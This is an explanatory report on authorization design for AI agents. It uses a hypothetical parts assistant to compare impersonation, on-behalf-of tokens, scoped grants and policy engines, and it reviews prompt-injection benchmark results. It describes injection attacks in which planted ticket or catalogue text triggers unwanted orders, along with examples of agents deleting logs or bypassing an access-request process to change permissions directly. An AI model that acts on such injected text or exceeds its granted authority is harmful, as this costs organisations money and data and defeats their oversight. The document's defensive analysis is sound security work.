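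In its confused deputy scenario, an organisation tries to reduce friction by giving a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. Other agents come to trust the agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's own, which delays detection.

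That scenario combines a compromised tool with a misled agent, so it is hard to say which safeguard would have stopped it. A shorter example in the same guidance is closer to the clerk's case. An agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

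The recommendations that bear most directly on this problem are to:

- limit each agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires, and never grant broad or unrestricted access;
- give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates;
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them;
- check identity and authorisation for every request at a central decision point;
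- have designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

These recommendations are sensible, but an agency could follow the advice on identity and per-request checks and still release unit B's inventory to the clerk. The check helps only if it also covers the user. The calendar example implies this, but the recommendations on privileges refer to the agent's task, so the owner still has to settle whether that task is answering one question or serving three units.

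The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the NSA, also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with practice in the NSA's own department, the Department of Defense, where Army Cyber Command is giving agents roles in defending and attacking networks. For the parts assistant, looking up stock fits the advice well, but creating purchase requests fits it only if the amounts are small or a person approves them.

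### Would a better-behaved model be enough?

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions, which is some evidence that permissions will matter less as models improve. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

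By July 2026 the lowest success rates for prompt injection had fallen. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's published figures for its Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rates were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agency's choice of model makes a large difference.

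These rates depend heavily on the test. In the benchmark Schneier quotes, single attempts against the previous Claude model, Opus 4.8, succeeded 0.5% of the time. In a coding environment, an attacker that adapted its methods succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports. Opus 5 did better in a browser, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That result does not carry over to a parts assistant with different tools and no such safeguards.

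The competition's figures could also overstate or understate the risk. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the conversation and told them which tool call to aim for, which real attackers would seldom know. But an attack generally counted only if the agent's final answer concealed it, and an unwanted order for pumps would still reach the ordering system even if the assistant mentioned it afterwards.

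Cheaper models may be much worse at resisting attacks. In separate tests by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, against 18.9% for 15 flagship models. These averages come from one author's set of attacks, and individual models varied widely, but the gap still matters to an agency that picks a low-cost model to answer thousands of routine stock questions.

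Training against more attacks doesn't reliably help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks was hijacked in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the version trained on 4,282 in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in new words. A supplier's claim to have tested thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

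Even a model that resisted every injection would not solve the clerk's case, because the clerk's question contains none. The model would instead have to refuse an honest request from the person it is serving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

Listing the clerk's permissions in the prompt would probably work most of the time, but false text could mislead the model about them. Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a false claim in a malicious document that a user has temporary administrator rights, stores it, and later acts on it. An assessor can test a permission check in ordinary code much more conclusively than whether a model will behave well.

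A better model helps most against orders that the supervisor is permitted to place but did not want, because the ordering system will not block a permitted request. If attackers planted text in 1,000 tickets and each had a 0.2% chance of success, they would get two orders through on average. At 7.03%, they would get about 70 through. An agency that cannot accept even two needs a further limit, such as human approval of each order or a credential that permits only the task the supervisor requested.

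The case for checking authority at the receiving system is therefore strong when a request exceeds the user's rights, and much weaker when it exceeds only the user's intent. The check also requires the receiving system to identify the user making the request, and the parts assistant's credential does not yet include that information.

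## Should the agent use its own identity, the user's, or both?

The parts assistant currently uses only its own account. It could instead present the clerk's credentials (impersonation) or a credential that names both the clerk and the assistant (on-behalf-of delegation). Either would let the ticket system apply the clerk's limits. The table compares the three designs.

| | Assistant's own account | Impersonation | On-behalf-of delegation |
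|---|---|---|---|
| Identity the receiving system gets | The assistant | The user | The user, with the assistant acting for them |
| Requests it can refuse | Those outside the assistant's permissions | Those outside the user's permissions | Those outside either set, or outside limits written in the credential |
| What its log records | The assistant read the ticket | The clerk read the ticket | The assistant read the ticket for the clerk |
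| Clerk asks for unit B's inventory | Released | Refused | Refused |
| Ticket text triggers an order in unit A when the supervisor wants a summary | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, unless the credential excludes orders |

The assistant's own account is the easiest to set up, and it works at night when nobody is signed in. It also identifies the caller as software, so the ticket system's owner can cap the assistant's requests or block it without blocking anyone else. But an investigator has to match the ticket system's log to the assistant's by time. If two clerks ask about pumps at the same moment, the investigator may not be able to tell whose question led to which entry.

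Impersonation would keep unit B's inventory from the clerk, because the inventory system would apply the clerk's rights. But it would also let the assistant do everything else its user can do. If the supervisor can approve orders, the assistant could too, and the ordering system could not enforce a rule that only people approve them. A log entry under an employee's account also may not show whether the employee or an agent acted, as Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security vendor Xage Security, points out in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

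NIST objects to impersonation for much the same reason. It wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It also warns that an agent can acquire a user's credentials by asking for them. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent request missing details from the user, which could include a password. Under the protocol, developers should not use elicitation for sensitive information.

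On-behalf-of delegation applies the user's access limits to the assistant and still identifies the assistant by name. But the organisation has to run a service that issues the credentials, and the receiving systems have to be able to read them.

### Token exchange

The established way to obtain such a credential is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, also known as RFC 8693. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. When the clerk asks about ticket 4471, the exchange could run as follows:

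1. The clerk signs in through the organisation's identity provider, which gives the parts assistant a token that names the clerk. This token is valid only at the assistant.
2. The model's output names "read tickets". The application's code sends the clerk's token to a token service, with a second token that proves the assistant's own identity. It also states which system it wants to call and which permission it wants.
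3. The token service checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that its policy lets the assistant act for the clerk.
4. The service issues a new token for the ticket system. It may grant less than the assistant requested, in which case its reply must state what it granted.
5. The assistant presents the new token. The ticket system checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient.
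6. The ticket system applies its rules for the clerk and for the assistant, returns the ticket and logs both names.

The new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "token-service",
  "sub": "clerk-unit-a",
  "act": { "sub": "parts-assistant" },
  "aud": "ticket-system",
  "scope": "read-tickets-unit-a",
  "iat": 1794837600,
  "exp": 1794837900
}
```

The first line names the issuer. The user is in `sub` (subject) and the agent is in `act` (actor). The audience, `aud`, is the only system that should accept the token, and `scope` is the permission it carries. The last two lines give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 300 seconds apart, so this token lasts five minutes. A signature, left out here, lets the ticket system detect any change to the token.

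If the model then calls "read inventory", the application has to make another token exchange, because the inventory system is not this token's audience. Answering the clerk's single question therefore takes two exchanged tokens.

Token Exchange does not guarantee that the new token names the agent. If the application leaves out its own token in step 2, the standard allows the service to issue one that names only the clerk. A supplier's claim to support RFC 8693 is therefore weak evidence of delegation, and an assessor should check an issued token for the `act` entry. The standard also lets the token service's policy determine which of the clerk's permissions the assistant may use.

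NIST recommends defending against stolen tokens with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to also prove that it holds a particular private key.

### Passing tokens to another service

In the Model Context Protocol, a server is a program that offers tools to an agent. If the parts assistant reaches the ticket system through such a server, the protocol forbids the server to forward the token it receives from the assistant, even though that would be the simplest approach to code. The server must also reject any token issued for a different service.

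If forwarding tokens were normal, the ticket system would have to accept tokens meant for other services. Any service that received the clerk's token could then use it elsewhere. An attacker who took over a minor server, such as one that converts part numbers, could present the clerk's token to the inventory system. The ticket system's log would also be unreliable, because the token would identify the assistant even though the server sent the request.

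*Delegation Without Trust* explains that the July 2026 version of the protocol's authorization rules ties each token to a specific server. The paper counts this as partial protection against stolen tokens but still rates the protocol as vulnerable to the confused deputy problem.

That rating seems fair, because the ban on forwarding does not determine whose authority the server uses for its next call. A server could obey the ban and still call the ticket system with its own service account, which has nine permissions. The clerk's limits would still be lost, only one step later. To keep them, the server has to exchange the clerk's token for one addressed to the ticket system, which the protocol allows but does not require.

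### The overlap of permissions

When a request names two parties, a simple rule is to allow it only if both hold the permission:

effective authority = U ∩ A

U is the set of permissions the user holds, A is the set the agent holds, and ∩ denotes the permissions in both. As under AC-6(8), this intersection gives the assistant two permissions when it works for the clerk and three when it works for the supervisor.

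The clerk's question about unit B now fails, whatever the model outputs, because "read inventory in unit B" is in A but not in U.

The planted purchase request still succeeds, because the assistant and the supervisor both have the permission it needs. The ordering system would log that the assistant placed the order for the supervisor. That entry correctly identifies whose authority the assistant used, but it wrongly implies that the supervisor wanted the order. It is still more useful than an entry that names only the supervisor, because an investigator would know to check what the assistant had been reading.

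The token's scope can add a third set, T, so that the effective authority is U ∩ A ∩ T. If the supervisor's request for a summary produced a token that only allowed reading tickets, the planted order would fail. But before the model reads anything hostile, someone has to work out which permissions a summary needs, and that is much harder than comparing two lists of permissions.

Limiting the agent's own permissions matters most when the user has broad permissions. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that a deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. If an administrator had typed that message, a check on the user's rights alone would have allowed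 the change, while a limit on the assistant's own permissions would have stopped it.

The overlap can also block legitimate work, such as the assistant's writes to an audit log that clerks must not edit. The application can avoid this by attaching the delegated token when it fetches a ticket for the clerk and the assistant's own token when it writes to the log. Ordinary code has to choose the token, because if the model chose, an injected instruction could make it select the assistant's own token and restore all nine permissions.

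The case is harder if the organisation wants clerks to know how many pumps it has in total but not how many each unit has. The assistant cannot add up the three units' figures using the clerk's authority, and giving it wider access would risk exposing them. The inventory system's owner would do better to add a function that returns only the total and let clerks use that.

The token service can calculate the overlap when it issues a token, or the receiving system can do it when a request arrives. Calculating it when the token is issued requires fewer lookups, but the result can go out of date. If the clerk moves to unit B two minutes after the token is issued, the token will still open unit A's tickets for another three minutes. That is probably acceptable for reading tickets, but a system that pays invoices should check again.

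### Chains of agents

Suppose the supervisor asks for a pump and the parts assistant hands the order to a purchasing agent. Each hop should only be able to narrow the grant:

G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂

G₀ is what the supervisor may do, G₁ is what the parts assistant may do for the supervisor, and G₂ is what the purchasing agent may do for the supervisor. ⊇ means that the set on its left contains everything in the set on its right. G₀ and G₁ each contain three permissions, and the assistant passes on only "create purchase request in unit A". The purchasing agent may have its own permission to order for every unit, but it cannot use that permission for the supervisor's request. If text in a supplier's catalogue misleads the purchasing agent, it can place a bad order for unit A but not for unit C.

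RFC 8693 can record the whole chain by nesting `act` entries, with the most recent agent outermost. Under the standard, however, receiving systems must base access decisions only on the user and the most recent agent, and earlier agents are informational. The ordering system would therefore not consider whether the parts assistant lacked a permission. The token service would have to apply that limit when it issues the purchasing agent's token, which the standard doesn't require. *Delegation Without Trust* accordingly gives Token Exchange full marks for recording the chain and partial marks for narrowing it.

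Narrowing would have helped in the earlier example, where an agent read an inbox and passed a payment request to a finance agent. The finance agent would have received a read-only token, and the payment service would have rejected the payment. But a finance agent with its own account could ignore the token and use that account to pay, so the payment service would have to restrict the account to payments that need no user, such as a fixed monthly bill.

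Transaction tokens, which the IETF is still drafting, are meant for requests that pass through many internal services. When the clerk's question arrives, a token service issues a short-lived signed token that records the clerk, a unique transaction number and facts about the request, such as unit A and ticket 4471. Each service sends this token to the next with its own request. A service several steps away can then refuse a call about unit C, because the transaction concerns unit A. According to NIST, the aim is to carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents, so that the authorization narrows as they delegate it.

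A transaction token is issued for a whole group of internal systems, and each service that passes it on still has to authenticate itself because the token does not prove who is calling. Sending it through several services therefore differs from the practice that the Model Context Protocol forbids, though the two look similar. The token is not useful outside the group, so if the order goes to the Defense Logistics Agency, the two organisations need a token exchange at the boundary.

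Ordinary code should fill in the facts in a transaction token, using sources such as the clerk's session or the ticket page the clerk had open. If the code copied them from the model's output, an injected "unit C" would reach every later service under a valid signature.

### Gaps in the existing tools

*Delegation Without Trust* is the more detailed of two 2026 papers on how much of this developers can already obtain. Written by two people at the agent security company VotalAI, it sets eight requirements for a system whose models an attacker may fully control. These include a traceable chain of delegation, authority that narrows at each hop, short-lived credentials and enforcement outside the model.

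Three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol met one fully and several partly. Only the LangGraph result comes from running the software, with a script in place of the model. The others come from inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and reading the protocol's specification.

The paper also rates nine standards and finds that none meets all eight requirements. No standard profile combines the standards, so developers cannot yet adopt a single specification for a token that narrows in scope at each hop, works only for the agent that receives it, expires quickly and is checked outside the model. The ratings are the paper's own interpretations. Its two tables are inconsistent about whether the Model Context Protocol helps with key rotation, revocation and audit, but this doesn't affect the main conclusion.

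The paper then presents a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every tool call. It withstood 11 direct attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked helper agent could perform all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad token, but an average of 1.5 under the broker. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

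The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks, because 1.5 was the average size of the task the scenarios gave the helper. The experiment shows that the broker enforces a grant correctly, but not that anyone can write the right grant for a real task. The paper acknowledges that the broker also fails if a thief can present the agent's identity as well as its token. The code has not been released, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests directly.

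*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* covers more ground but reports no experiments. It reviews 89 sources, chosen from about 180 candidates, and compares existing mechanisms with seven requirements. It argues that each tool call needs one record of whose authority the agent is using and another of where the text that prompted the call came from.

The second record could catch what the overlap misses. In the planted order, the authority correctly traces to the supervisor, while the instruction traces to the notes on a ticket. But text from both sources goes into the same prompt, and it is difficult to establish which source caused a particular output.

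The review names enforcement at the moment of the tool call and "aggregation bounds" as the main unresolved gaps. Aggregation is a problem when each read is allowed but the combination reveals more than it should. The supervisor may read any ticket and any stock level in unit A, and the overlap would allow an assistant to read all of them each morning. The assistant could then work out how many vehicles the unit cannot repair, which may be more sensitive than any single ticket. Booth and colleagues also ask in their concept paper whether a user may see the data an agent has combined.

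### Smart-card logins

Military staff normally sign in with a Common Access Card, which holds a private key. The clerk inserts the card and types a PIN, and the card uses the key to sign a fresh piece of data. The key never leaves the card, so the assistant cannot copy it and present it to the ticket system. This makes the simplest form of impersonation difficult, but it also means the assistant cannot simply pass on the clerk's login.

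The identity provider fills this gap by checking the card's signature and certificate and then issuing the token in step 1 of the exchange. That token can record that the clerk used a card and a PIN, and the token service can copy this record into the new token. The ordering system could then refuse purchase requests from anyone who signed in by a weaker method. But the ticket system no longer examines the card itself, so it depends on the identity provider to check it properly. Systems that have not yet joined an approved identity provider cannot use this arrangement.

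Removing the card doesn't cancel tokens that already exist. If the clerk removes the card and goes home, the exchanged token will expire within five minutes. But if the token from step 1 lasts eight hours, the assistant can keep exchanging it for new ones all evening. The first token must also be short-lived, or the token service must be able to detect when the clerk's session has ended.

### Older systems that accept only one account

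Some older systems cannot read tokens and recognise only the accounts on their own list. If the inventory system is one of these, the organisation can again put a small conventional program in front of it. This gateway accepts the delegated token, checks the permissions of both the clerk and the assistant, and then calls the inventory system from the single account.

The overlap still applies, but now the gateway enforces it. The gateway must be the only program that holds the account's secret, or the assistant could bypass it. The gateway also needs a current list of what each user may do. The inventory system's log will show only the gateway's account, so the gateway has to keep its own log showing the clerk and the assistant. If the old system has a spare reference field, the gateway can put a request number there so an investigator can match the two logs.

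Writing the clerk's name in a comment field without a gateway would help with tracing, but the old system would not check it.

Windows networks also offer Kerberos constrained delegation, which lets an application obtain a credential in a user's name for a list of approved systems, even when the user signed in with a smart card. An old Windows-based ordering system could then apply the supervisor's rights without being modified. This is still impersonation, and the log would normally name only the supervisor, but the list of approved systems makes it much narrower than sharing a login. It is a reasonable stopgap for reading stock levels but a poor one for creating orders.

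### Agents that run without a user

The Amazon Web Services documentation *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from agents started by a schedule, an event, an alarm or another agent. An agent acting for a user should stay within that user's permissions. A nightly stock check has no user whose permissions could limit it, so it needs its own account, with the three permissions to read inventory and none of the other six.

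If the job stored a long-lived token from the person who set it up, the check would run with that person's rights, and the log would record that person as reading the inventory at two in the morning. When they left the organisation, the job would either fail or continue in their name.

AWS includes agents started by other agents in its autonomous category, but some of these agents still act for a user. If the clerk's question started the parts assistant and the assistant started a helper, treating the helper as autonomous would mean that the limits on the clerk's access no longer applied to it. A better test is whether a person's request began the chain.

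Access to the results of a scheduled job also needs limits. If the nightly check saves one report on all three units and the assistant can read it to anyone, the clerk will still get unit B's pump count. The organisation should store each unit's results separately. If the check finds a shortage, it can draft an order for that unit's supervisor to submit in the morning, so that the ordering system can apply the supervisor's authority.

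### Should an agent have any of the user's rights?

Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), would give agents minimal privileges of their own. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said on 21 October, as MeriTalk (2026) reports. He thinks today's models are not mature enough for that unless an agency has strong risk management and has analysed and segmented its networks.

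This is a good argument against impersonation but a weak one against delegation. Under delegation, the agent gets only the permissions it shares with the user, and the agency can keep the agent's own set as small as it likes. Even if Rojas were an administrator, an agent with permission only to read tickets could do nothing more on his behalf.

Sometimes the agent's own account, with limited permissions, is enough even when a user is present. If an assistant answers questions from maintenance manuals that every employee may read, the user's identity doesn't affect the access decision. A single account doesn't work well when users have different rights. Suppose a supervisor may place orders that a clerk may not. An account with permission to place those orders would give the clerk too much access, but without that permission the agent couldn't place them for the supervisor.

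An agent can also act in the user's name without the user's approval. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, said at the same event that a human must always be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies with reduced staff could keep a person involved at every step. Using a delegated token does not settle their disagreement, because the planted order would carry the supervisor's name even though the supervisor never saw it.

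Delegation is the better default for anything a user asks the parts assistant to do, and the assistant should use its own account only for its logs and the nightly check. The case for delegation is strongest for purchase requests, where granting authority by mistake costs money. For stock levels that the organisation is willing to show all its staff, widening the clerks' permissions would be simpler.

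### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project that began with the February concept paper. Besides asking about delegation, Booth and colleagues asked how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when that person has to approve an action. They proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. Their possible use cases were agents for everyday office work, security and software development. The parts assistant is closest to the office-work use case.

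The centre received about 650 emailed responses, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity program. He said respondents disagreed about whether to extend existing identity standards or make a more radical change, and that more favoured extending them (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, 2026). One submission, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes, called for standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the person who authorised it. A token that names both the agent and the person already does part of this, but only among systems that trust the same issuer.

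NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and is inviting further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

On 27 October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the principles treat each agent as having its own identity, which an organisation can trace to whoever launched the agent. They also call for combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions to stop a confused deputy. The combination matters because a token that names the clerk has no effect if the inventory system ignores the name. NIST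 acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

The centre plans to demonstrate the principles in working systems. Greatwood's article says that in September the centre outlined a demonstration in DevSecOps, the practice of combining software development, security and operations. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Explores AI's Role in DevSecOps*, NIST's Michael Ogata said the aim was to give agents identities and credentials, authorise their actions and keep those actions traceable to accountable people. NIST has also widened the project to include consumer agents, while the concept paper covered only agents inside an enterprise.

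Software development is a convenient place to start because many of its tools already accept tokens. It may be less informative for a military owner whose inventory system recognises one account and whose users sign in with cards. The project's final product will be a practice guide with example architectures and build details from NCCoE's laboratory. The guide would be more useful to such an owner if at least one example included an older system behind a gateway.

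## How narrow can access be when the task is not known in advance?

A delegated token can be limited to the permissions a task needs, but somebody has to decide what those are before the model has chosen its steps. When the clerk asks whether the pump for ticket 4471 is in stock, the parts assistant doesn't know the part number until it has read the ticket. If the ticket lists a substitute part, the assistant needs a second stock lookup. If the supervisor asks it to order whatever the ticket calls for, it has to read the ticket to find out whether it needs to order anything.

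Letting the model choose its own access works badly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five things an agency can narrow: the tools the model sees, whether the current step may use a tool, the values in the call, the data that comes back, and the authority that passes to a helper agent. To check stock, for example, the assistant needs only the part number from ticket 4471, so the application could limit the returned data to that field and leave out the notes that contain the planted instruction. This wouldn't work for a summary, which has to cover the notes.

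An agency can limit access by role, by task, through a policy engine that checks each call, through permissions that can only narrow as agents delegate work, or through a combination of these. The methods differ in who decides what access a task needs, and in whether that decision comes before or after the model has read hostile content.

### A fixed set for each role

A person decides in advance what each role can do. The split accounts suggested under AC-6 are an example, with a read-only stock role for each unit and an ordering role that can also create purchase requests. A stock question from unit A would run under that unit's stock role, whether the clerk or the supervisor asked it.

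A hostile ticket cannot add permissions to a role, but it could change which role the assistant uses if the model picks the role after reading the ticket. It is safer for the user to pick the role with a button, or for ordinary code to pick it before the application fetches any tickets.

Roles are simple to review, but each must be broad enough for its most demanding task. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes how an agent usually holds every tool its role might need, whatever the task. For example, an assistant with an ordering role would keep its permission to order even while summarising a ticket. Noyan proposes keeping the role as an upper limit, using a classifier to narrow access to the task, and adding rules against dangerous combinations of permissions.

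A mistake in an agent's role can also do more damage than one in an ordinary service account, because one agent workflow may cross several systems (Microsoft, 2026). MeriTalk reports that Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommends dividing such a workflow among several agents and giving each only the privileges its actions need. This narrows each role, but the agents then have to pass work to one another without passing on too much authority.

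### Access for one task at a time

Access can also start at almost nothing and grow when a task needs it. The Model Context Protocol recommends this approach, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that works this way for agents connected to a user's email, calendar and similar services:

1. The user makes a request, and the agent's model drafts a plan listing the tool calls it expects to make.
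2. A solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan.
3. If the agent lacks any of them, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for this session or always, or refuse.
4. MiniScope gives the agent a session token and keeps the user's real credentials to itself.
5. MiniScope checks each tool call against the session's permissions. If the call passes, MiniScope attaches the real credentials and forwards it.
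6. When the session ends, MiniScope discards every permission that the user did not choose to allow always.

The solver is necessary because services bundle calls into OAuth scopes, and several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 available calls. The solver looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if the solver picks scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(s) depends on how many different calls the scope permits. Every call in the plan must fall under at least one chosen scope.

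*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* observes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether this minimum is unique. Suppose one scope lets the assistant read tickets in units A and B, and another lets it read tickets and inventory in unit A. Both permit two kinds of access and cover ticket 4471, so the solver could choose either. An organisation that wants to keep its units apart would prefer the second, but counting calls doesn't distinguish them.

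Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. They also had five models choose the scopes. The three commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose the minimum scopes 70–83% of the time, and the two open models 20–34%. For tasks that spanned several services, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more calls than necessary on average. Newer models may choose better, but the solver is also much faster. For tasks across several services, a run took about 5 seconds with the solver and 20 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time.

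The same solver found excess access in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions that covered 50 calls when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although the product described its functions as read-only. OpenAI may have corrected this since 2025.

The solver finds the least access for the model's plan, which may not be the least access for the user's request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The model adds the deletion to its plan, the solver works out which permission a deletion needs, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. The user refuses and the task stops, which is safe but leaves the email unanswered. A user who expected a request for permission to send a message might well have approved full access.

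If a model plans after reading untrusted text, security depends entirely on how the user answers when asked to confirm a request. Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how often attacks succeeded. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The simulation could not measure how carefully real people would read the questions.

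Choosing "always" also defeats the purpose of temporary access, because every later session starts with that permission. *CreepScope* (2026) treats correct authorization of individual calls and least privilege over an agent's lifetime as different properties; an agent can pass every authorization check and still keep authority it no longer needs.

### A policy engine outside the model

A policy engine compares each tool call, including its values, with a set of rules. In ScopeGate, the checking program written by Mellafe Zuvic, the operator writes the rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them for each task. If the supervisor asked for whatever part ticket 4471 needs, Progent would work roughly as follows:

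1. A policy model reads the supervisor's request and the list of tools, but not the ticket. It writes a rule that allows "read tickets" for ticket 4471 only.
2. Ordinary code checks every call the agent makes and refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. The ticket comes back and calls for a pump. The policy model reads it and proposes a second rule, which allows a purchase request in unit A for one pump.
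4. A solver compares the old policy with the new one. If the new policy allows any call that the old one did not, Progent asks for approval. Otherwise it adopts the new policy automatically.

If P is the old policy, P′ the new one and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, Progent makes the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent's access can therefore shrink without anyone's consent, but it cannot grow. This holds even if the ticket misleads the policy model, because the solver doesn't interpret the ticket.

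Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. An attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and succeeds if the agent carries it out. The benchmark measures how often attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

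With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

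The 1.0% attack success rate depended largely on GPT-4o writing sensible rules, so it is a weaker test of the solver than it seems. Shi and colleagues configured Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver could detect a wider policy, but the policy took effect anyway. Using only the first policy, written before the agent read anything, cut attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The reviewer had little to read because only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

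GPT-4o is now several generations old, and current models resist many more injections on their own. Progent still helped with a stronger model, reducing the attack success rate against an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. It also kept the rate at around 1% when the researchers connected it to LangChain and other widely used agent software, although the tools were still AgentDojo's simulations.

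Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate rules out this design because no part of its policy may come from a model's output, even output produced offline beforehand. The concern is that an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. This objection is strong against step 3, where the policy model reads the ticket, but weaker against step 1, where the model may make mistakes but receives only a signed-in user's request, with no planted text to follow.

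Hand-written rules have a drawback too, because the operator must foresee every task. An agency could reasonably use both hand-written and model-written rules. Progent lets an organisation set fixed rules that the model's rules cannot override. If the parts assistant's owner forbade orders of more than four pumps, a misled policy model could still allow an unwanted order, but only for four pumps or fewer.

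### Grants that only narrow

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply the narrowing rule for chains of agents to more than a list of permissions. Their grants specify who holds the grant, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. The system works in four steps:

1. A trusted program called an adapter turns the user's request into the first grant, using templates.
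2. An agent that wants help requests a grant for its helper. A monitor issues it only if it adds nothing to the agent's own grant and allows fewer further delegations.
3. The helper's model proposes an action. The monitor checks it against every part of the helper's grant, and checks that all the grants above it are still active.
4. If someone cancels a grant, every grant below it stops working too.

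If the parts assistant passed an order to a purchasing agent, the grant might allow that agent to send unit A's order only to the ordering system. Text in a supplier's catalogue could not add an outside address to the grant.

The adapter decides what access the whole task needs, and the models can only divide up what it grants. But a model that has read hostile text might pass its helper all the access it holds, because the rule lets a helper's grant match its parent's in everything but the number of delegations left. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes the same weakness in coding agents, where a single model decision determines both the subtask and the authority requested for it.

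That paper's system, CapScope, limits the damage by having a model predict what the whole task will need before it sees any files or tool output. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on access for the agent and all its helpers. Hostile text in the files or tool output can't influence the ceiling, but the prediction also can't account for needs that only become apparent from reading them.

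Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five simulated workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. In the most realistic test, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless runs, and each check took one or two millionths of a second.

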